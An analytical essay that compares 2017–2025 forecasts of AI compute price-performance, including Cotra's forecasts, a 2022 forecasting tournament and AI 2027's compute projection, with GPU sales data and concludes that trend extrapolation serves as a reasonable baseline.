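A forecast can be judged only against an outcome that uses the same measure, price and period. The 2018 question *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* on the forecasting website Metaculus attracted 47 forecasters and resolved as "Ambiguous".

#### Two forecasts from 2017

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) gives growth of 15% to 26% a year. Extending that range would have worked well for 32-bit computing, since GPU price-performance grew 21% a year from 2015 to 2022 in Coyle and Hampton's data.

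The same trend was much too slow for AI. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), a blog post, forecast that AI computing would become about ten times cheaper per decade until after 2030, which is 26% a year. Between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its H100 of 2022, computation per dollar rose 17-fold. If using numbers with fewer bits accounts for a factor of two, the remaining gain is 8.5-fold, or 43% a year. The forecast rate would give a fourfold gain over the same six years.

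The author knew that GPUs and ordinary processors had diverged, and based the forecast on an experience curve for AI hardware. But he attributed much of the recent growth in Nvidia's sales to fads and expected shipments to grow only about 15% a year. The accuracy of the experience-curve forecast depended on this estimate of production.

#### Cotra's forecast

Cotra assumes a doubling time of 2.5 years from 2025 onwards, with progress levelling off after about six orders of magnitude. The sales record ends in 2025, so its doubling time of 1.7 years doesn't test her assumption. The assumption was reasonable given the history, since Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, the 2022 study of 470 GPUs, found a doubling time of 2.46 years. It is also too early to judge the objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that her rate is too optimistic for a 50-year forecast.

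In 2020 she forecast that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, and in 2022 she raised this to 3.8 × 10^18. These forecasts can be checked against Epoch AI's average for late 2025, which works out to about 88 billion 16-bit operations per second per dollar of chips. The table assumes that the chips run for three years at the share of peak speed used in each forecast. The last column also assumes that servers, electricity and buildings double the cost.

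| Forecast for 2025 | Share of peak speed | Operations per dollar, forecast | Outcome, chips only | Outcome, all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2020 | One-third | 0.4 × 10^18 | 2.8 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Made in 2022 | One-half | 3.8 × 10^18 | 4.1 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^18 |

The first forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 to 7, and the second was roughly right. Converting the outcomes to 2020 dollars would raise them by about a quarter.

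Cotra gave three reasons for the revision. Nvidia's A100 was two to three times as powerful as the chip she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and programs were reaching a larger share of peak speed. Only the first is an improvement in hardware. At a doubling every 2.5 years, growth would take eight years to make up for a starting level that was 9.5 times too low. Checking what large buyers paid would therefore have helped her forecast more than refining the growth rate.

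#### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants and closed in October 2022. Participants forecast the lowest retail price of a fixed amount of computing speed on a widely used processor. Converted to Cotra's units, the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar, with a 90% interval of 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18.

Hadshar concluded in 2023 that both this forecast and Cotra's were already inaccurate, and that Cotra's would prove closer. However, the two forecasts concern different prices, because Cotra allowed for bulk discounts and for chips designed for AI, both of which the tournament's question excluded.

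A gaming card is a fairer test of the tournament's forecast. The RTX 4090, on sale by 2023, performed about 52 trillion 32-bit operations per second for each $1,000. If it runs for three years at a third of that speed, a dollar buys 1.6 × 10^18 operations, which is 2.3 times the median forecast and just above the interval. Assuming a shorter lifetime would reduce this figure in proportion. The forecast was probably too low even for retail prices, partly because some participants relied on old data and predicted future prices higher than current retail prices.

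The tournament's forecast of a doubling every 4.1 years covers 2024 to 2050, so nobody can judge its accuracy yet. But the tournament's other results support using trends as a baseline. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers 38 resolved questions on several subjects, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of many people's answers was considerably more accurate, but there was no good evidence that it beat the algorithm either.

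#### Projections from 2023 and 2025

The 2023 post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* projects a tenfold gain by 2030 if growth continues at a constant rate. That rate is 39% a year, which would give a 2.5-fold gain in 2.75 years, the same as the gain in Epoch AI's sales data between early 2023 and late 2025. The post's accelerating curve would have given a nearly eightfold gain over the same period, even if growth had not accelerated further.

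AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 with a scenario about rapid AI progress, extended a historical trend of 35% a year in chip efficiency. It projected that the total cost of owning one H100's worth of computing would fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, so computing per dollar would also grow by 35% a year. The projected cost fell from $40,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025, so a dollar would buy 1.6 times as much computing.

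In Epoch AI's sales data, which cover only chips, the average dollar bought 1.9 times as much computing performance in 2025 as in 2024. AI 2027 also projected that the electrical power needed for each H100-equivalent would fall by a quarter in 2025. If chips were half of the total cost and the other half fell in line with power, the total would have dropped by 36%, and a dollar would have bought about 1.6 times as much. The projection for 2025 is therefore consistent with the sales data, although the even split is an assumption.

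The memory shortage makes the projected falls to $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027 less likely, but Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover those years yet.
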